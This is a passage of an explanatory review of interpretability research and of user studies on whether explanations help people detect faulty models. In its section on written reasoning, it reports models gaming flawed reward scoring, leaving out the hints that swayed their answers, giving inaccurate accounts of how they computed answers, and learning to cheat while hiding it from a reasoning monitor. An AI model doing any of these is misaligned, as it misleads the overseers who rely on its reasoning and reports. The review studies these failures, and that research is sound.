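The probe result has two weaknesses. The network may contain the information without using it, as with the mass of a particle jet. An untrained network of the same design might also contain it, as in the drug-discovery study, and would be a harder baseline to beat than the raw coordinates.

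*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the bins instead. Neighbouring bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn from data that they are close together. In the original network's representation of the bins, the best linear direction accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly calculate r, let alone 1/r².

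Another experiment used a simpler simulation, with one planet and a fixed sun. It used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. The network's representations depended on how many past positions it received.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |

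With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With only two, it can't fit an ellipse well, but it can use the approximation

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

where r(t) is the planet's position and a is its acceleration. This requires the acceleration, and therefore the force. The version that saw more positions made better long-range predictions, so there was no reason for training to favour Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses.

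A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different correct regularity. Liu and colleagues show this only for their own networks. The original network may have learned ellipses only roughly or not at all. The original study does show that its network made nearly perfect predictions without learning a version of Newton's law that it could apply to a new task.

Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may learn only enough about the board to predict the next move. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

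They also gave orbits and ten force values per solar system to three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and newer models have replaced all three. The much larger orbit experiment is also weak evidence about such models, because its network was trained only on orbits. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling that network a "foundation model" for a similar reason.

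### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for patterns in a network's internal values without being told what they are. It is a small second network that rewrites those values, h, as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time:

z = TopK(ReLU(We(h − b) + c))

ĥ = Wd z + d

Each entry of z is the strength of one internal feature (a direction in the network's values, unlike an input feature such as age). ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and TopK keeps only the strongest features. Training adjusts the matrices We and Wd and the constants b, c and d to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h.

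To find out what a feature represents, an analyst looks at the inputs that activate it most. A S and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on their drug-discovery network, which describes each molecule with 256 numbers. In one run, separate features responded to fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. Each element was present in all 30 molecules that activated its feature most, but in no more than 17% of a comparison group that didn't activate it.

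They also set single features to zero and measured how much worse their probes became. In the clearest cases, the probe for the property associated with the feature got worse by roughly 8 to 23 times as much as the others. But they didn't generate new molecules with the features removed, so the experiment doesn't show that the network uses these features to design molecules.

### Do the same features reappear?

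If a feature reflects something real in the network, a second autoencoder trained with a different random seed should learn the same feature. Researchers compare features from two runs by the cosine similarity of their vectors a and b, a · b/(|a||b|), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the drug-discovery network, only 2.71% of features had a match above 0.5. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports far better agreement for a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

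| | Drug-discovery network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What each input is | A molecule | A sentence of written reasoning |
| Features in the autoencoder | 1,024 | 15 |
| Average cosine of the matches | 0.237 | 0.886 |
| Share of features matched above 0.7 | 0.97% | 93.3% |

The 93% figure is the share of features with a match above 0.7, so the comparable figure for the drug-discovery network is 0.97%, not 2.71%. Even random directions in that network would have had an average best match of 0.214, so most of its features reappeared no more than chance would predict.

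The size of the autoencoder probably explains much of the gap. An autoencoder with 15 features for thousands of internal values per sentence can capture only the strongest patterns, and every run produces roughly the same ones. One with 1,024 features for 256 numbers can divide up the same information in many ways. For example, eight directions spaced evenly around a circle could all be rotated slightly and still describe points on the circle about equally well. The large autoencoder's features changed between runs, but its reconstructions were accurate in every run.

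Venhoff and colleagues cite a rate of about 30% for large autoencoders on language models, which also suggests that size matters. But the two studies use different networks and data too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Isolating it would require training autoencoders of several sizes on the same network.

The threshold for counting a feature as recovered also matters. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Across three seeds, 55% of the features switched between "recovered" and "not recovered", although the average similarity hardly changed. This is weak evidence about real networks, because Tajfar and Tajfar tested no real language models and AI agents drafted the experiments and proofs.

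Both studies in the table retrained only the autoencoder, so they measure whether the analysis is repeatable, much like rerunning LIME with a new seed. Neither shows whether the features would reappear if someone retrained the network itself.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace how a network gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a trained stand-in that computes with sparse features, then drew a separate graph for each prompt. The nodes are words and active features, and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another.

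The graph describes the stand-in, so, as with any surrogate, it may not reflect how the original model works. The researchers tested the important arrows on the original model by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the answer changed as the graph predicted. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In one prompt, the model had to add 36 and 59. The graph had two main paths. One estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described a different calculation, the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to add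 in some other way.

Researchers compared the model's internal steps with medical knowledge. They gave it the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the model hadn't written down a diagnosis. These features connected the symptoms in the prompt to the suggestion, as a doctor would. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

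This is good evidence about one prompt. To test a regularity such as "high blood pressure in late pregnancy makes pre-eclampsia more likely", an analyst would have to vary the blood pressure across many case descriptions and check whether both the features and the answers change.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other text, so it may not explain how the model reached its answer. To test this, researchers usually add something to the prompt that should be irrelevant, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

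In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned biases added to the prompt. In one version, they arranged the examples at the start of the prompt so that the correct answer was always "A". This and similar changes lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. They read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

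In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "A". When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

The rate at which a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer needs a correction, because models sometimes change their answers at random. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to the two other wrong options 6 times in total, an average of 3 per option. About 3 of the 30 switches to the hinted option are then probably random too. If the reasoning mentions the hint 8 times, the corrected rate is 8 out of 27, or 30%, instead of 8 out of 30, or 27%.

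Chen and colleagues also trained models in environments where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Some models repeatedly answered "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time. In their 2025 results, the rate of these unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model didn't mention most of the hints in its reasoning in the other experiment, so a single rate can't describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

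Leaving out a hint also doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints too complicated to use without working them out in writing, and the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning is therefore more informative about difficult steps than about simple influences, such as a preference for option "A" or a patient's ethnicity in a medical question.

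Experiments on a model's internal values can show whether the steps in its reasoning affect its answers. Venhoff and colleagues sorted sentences of written reasoning into a few categories by their internal features. For each category, they found a direction in the internal values that made an ordinary model reason in that way, and they added it at selected points in the text. For four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, this closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the ordinary and the reasoning model. It changed only around 5% to 12% of the words or word pieces. For four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, it closed 11% of the gap.

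These kinds of steps therefore seem to contribute to correct answers, at least in the first group. But the reasoning model still determined where to intervene and which direction to add, which may account for some of the gain. The experiment also doesn't test whether any particular sentence accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. In one test, a second model that read the first model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning therefore needs to know whether its developers trained that reasoning to look acceptable.

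## Do explanations help people notice faulty reasoning?

Every check described so far depends on a person noticing a problem in a curve, a list of attributions or a written argument. To find out how often people notice, researchers build models with known faults and observe how people interpret the explanations.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in US census data from 1994 and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to explore a model. Six explored an additive model using its curves, and five explored a LightGBM model using SHAP plots.

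| Planted fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 of 11 |

These rates are generous because the researchers asked about each affected feature and counted any sign of confusion as noticing. The participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

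In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw scrambled plots in which the least important features appeared as the most important. The scrambling lowered their confidence in the model, but it didn't detectably change how ready they thought the model was for use, and few people wrote that they were suspicious. About two thirds of all participants gave the model a high readiness rating.

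Everyone in both studies had explanations, so the results can't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults with only the data and predictions.

### Transparent models and unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them.

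The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. A short formula with two features made it easier to guess what the model would predict, but it didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them.

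Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, some people got a message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. In practice, a program would have to find such cases first, for example with the outlier searches a bank can run on its applicants.

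The researchers had chosen the apartment by reading the formula, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The formula therefore helped the researchers find a fault, even though it hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment. An analyst who audits a model is also looking for faults, while a loan officer with a queue of applicants is closer to the participants.

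### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The message about bedrooms told people where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without such a hint in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which a text tag, stripes or a blurred background marked one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on this shortcut, they added it to pictures of other classes. They called a classifier faulty if its predictions for more than 85% of those pictures switched to the shortcut's class, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for any shortcut or class.

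They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One group got a warning about possible shortcuts and the other didn't. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
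|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the faulty model, and that with a warning, only the concept test did. In the unwarned group, saliency maps and concept tests lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the conclusion is fair, but these explanations may have made people uneasy without showing them why. The influential images made people lukewarm about both models, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

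Part of the difficulty is that a saliency map can only highlight what is in the picture. If a model relies on a hospital's tag but the analyst only looks at X-rays without tags, no map will highlight the tag. When the tag is present, maps can highlight it even if the model ignores it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs, the four methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on a model that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 on a model that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it until someone adds the tag to other pictures and reruns the model.

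*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for how well a method reveals them. A high score would show that the explanation contains information about the shortcut, but a person would still have to notice it.

People seem to notice faults more easily when they know what kind to look for. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) gave people simulated parole recommendations with explanations about fairness, and reports that their decisions became fairer. Those explanations directed people to a particular fault, whereas people looking at a risk curve have to recognize on their own that an unexpected dip may be one.

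### Clinicians and biased models

Specialists should do better than laypeople because they have expectations to compare an explanation with. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in JAMA with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some descriptions came with AI predictions, and some of those predictions came from deliberately biased models. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

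| Predictions | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes a benefit of 7 points, which would have removed more than half of the harm, so the trial doesn't prove that the explanations were useless. But nobody could rely on them as a safeguard. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

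Other studies of specialists have found similar results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

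Experience gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

### Agreement and correct reliance

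Many studies measure whether explanations make people agree with a model more often. If the model is usually right, more agreement means more correct decisions, even if people get no better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) adds plain-language explanations to an AI's advice and separates their effect on agreement from their effect on people's ability to spot mistakes.

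| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first change is statistically significant. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the change in correct decisions is

4.7p − 2.3(1 − p) percentage points

This is positive when p is above about 33%. An AI that is right 75% of the time would produce a gain of about 3 points, so explanations would appear to work in a study that measured only overall accuracy.

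Some studies can't show whether explanations help people notice wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge, so anything that made people trust the advice more would also have made them more accurate.

The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In one of the 11, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The review also reports that in three of the 11, including that one, clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much or favoured what they already believed.

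### Explanations written by language models

The evidence is mixed on whether language models make over-reliance worse. They might, because they can write a fluent argument for any answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
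|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, although people still missed more than half of the wrong answers. One likely reason the explanations helped is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it.

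Two other experiments fit this reading. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who saw fact-checking explanations that picked out the relevant parts of the evidence didn't rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanations. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged a chatbot's false claims about data to be less accurate when each claim had a link to the analysis behind it. A loan officer given SHAP values has no comparable evidence to check, because the values can only be checked against the model.

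Links to evidence don't fully protect people from wrong answers, though. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians received skin-related questions with a language model's answers and citations, without being told that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites another dermatology experiment, by Xu and colleagues. In that experiment, explanations, including some by language models, made laypeople defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

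The earlier findings therefore hold for saliency maps and most advice to clinicians, but they need to be qualified for explanations that readers can check for themselves.

### Similar cases as explanations

People can also check past cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified people's incomes and short biographies. Similar past cases were the only kind of explanation that improved their overall performance. On the income task, people who saw highlighted features did worse than people without AI advice.

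The result was different for radiologists. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues found that explanations based on features of the case improved accuracy more than those based on prototypes. The studies don't contradict each other, because a prototype, unlike the nearest past case, may look little like the current patient. The feature-based explanations also made radiologists more receptive to the AI, which helps only when the AI is right.

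### Do explanations persuade more than they inform?

Most explanations give reasons for a model's prediction, whether or not it is correct. If readers find the reasons convincing, they will agree more often with both correct and incorrect predictions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the resulting unwarranted trust the "white box paradox". *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to everyday questions were. Arguments written by language models raised or lowered the ratings, depending on which side they took, even though people need no help with such questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were very effective at arguing for false answers to scientific questions. People relied less on assistants that had been unhelpful before, so feedback about past mistakes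 gave some protection.

One reply is that the displays are at fault. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) used five tools, including SHAP, LIME and anchors, to explain biased models to non-experts. The better people understood a display, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted the model, as they should with an informative explanation. But changing the design so that people saw less bias increased their trust, even when they still understood the display well. A company could use such a design to make a biased model look acceptable. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) added persuasive extras, such as accuracy statistics, to explanations of a discriminatory model. It concluded that these extras led to unjustified support for the model, based on a study of 83 crowdworkers.

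Training users is another possible remedy, but there is less evidence for it. Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial, yet few could describe the plots correctly afterwards. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners used a new tool successfully but struggled with background concepts, and the paper recommends tutorials even for experienced users. Neither study had a comparison group without a tutorial.

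Making people commit to an expectation first has better support. In the third apartment experiment, where people did this, the visible formula was no longer a disadvantage, although that experiment also differed from the first two in other ways, such as a shorter training phase. In a model check, a doctor would sketch the expected curve for age before seeing the model's.

Readable models remove the risk that an explanation misdescribes the model. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with additive curves read their plots more accurately than people with SHAP plots, and scrambled plots made them more sceptical of the model. But the data scientist who accepted the spike at age 38 was looking at an additive curve, so people can still accept a fault when the explanation shows it accurately.

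### What a sound trial would need

A bank or hospital can't learn from any of these experiments how often its own specialists would find an unsuspected fault in a model's reasoning. A trial to measure that would have to meet several conditions.

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Planted faults, and some sound models | Nobody knows the right answer, or people who suspect everything get full marks |
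| Specialists as participants | People have no expectations to compare the model with |
| A group that sees the same predictions without explanations | The explanations get credit for faults that people would have found anyway |
| A group with scrambled explanations | Any chart might make people look harder, or reassure them |
| No hint about the fault for some participants | The trial tests only known kinds of fault |
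| Naming the fault as the main outcome | Trust or agreement takes the place of detection |

Researchers can use scrambled explanations even in studies with doctors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons attached to an AI's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. Such explanations can also do harm. In experiments with 1,150 people, *Sparks of Explainability* found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

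Self-reports are a poor substitute for testing whether people detect faults. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, measures how well people think they understand charts of a model's behaviour and how much they trust those charts. The data scientists who missed most of the planted faults would have scored well on these measures. Trust is still worth recording because it can help explain why detection improved or didn't. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together.

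How often people report faults in sound models matters as much as how often they notice real ones. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a jump in risk at €50,000, and 30% of loan officers without explanations report it, while 10% report the same jump in a model that doesn't have it. With explanations, those rates rise to 60% and 50%. Detection has doubled, but a report of the jump is now much weaker evidence that the model has it.

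The trial would also need more specialists than most studies recruit. If explanations raised the detection rate from 20% to 40%, the number of people per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result would be about

n = 7.84 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.4 − 0.2)² = 78

Three groups would need about 235 specialists in total. Recruiting that many is feasible, since *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) analysed complete responses from 228 physicians. Each physician also made one decision without AI, and only 47.1% of these decisions were optimal, which gives a baseline for judging the advice. Asking fewer people to judge more models is a weaker design, because one person's judgements resemble each other. For example, the 736 decisions in the dermatology study came from only 46 physicians.

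Faults should also be rare in trials. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, but a specialist who sees one faulty pattern in a hundred may stop looking for them. A trial with faults in half its models would probably overestimate how many faults people catch in daily work.
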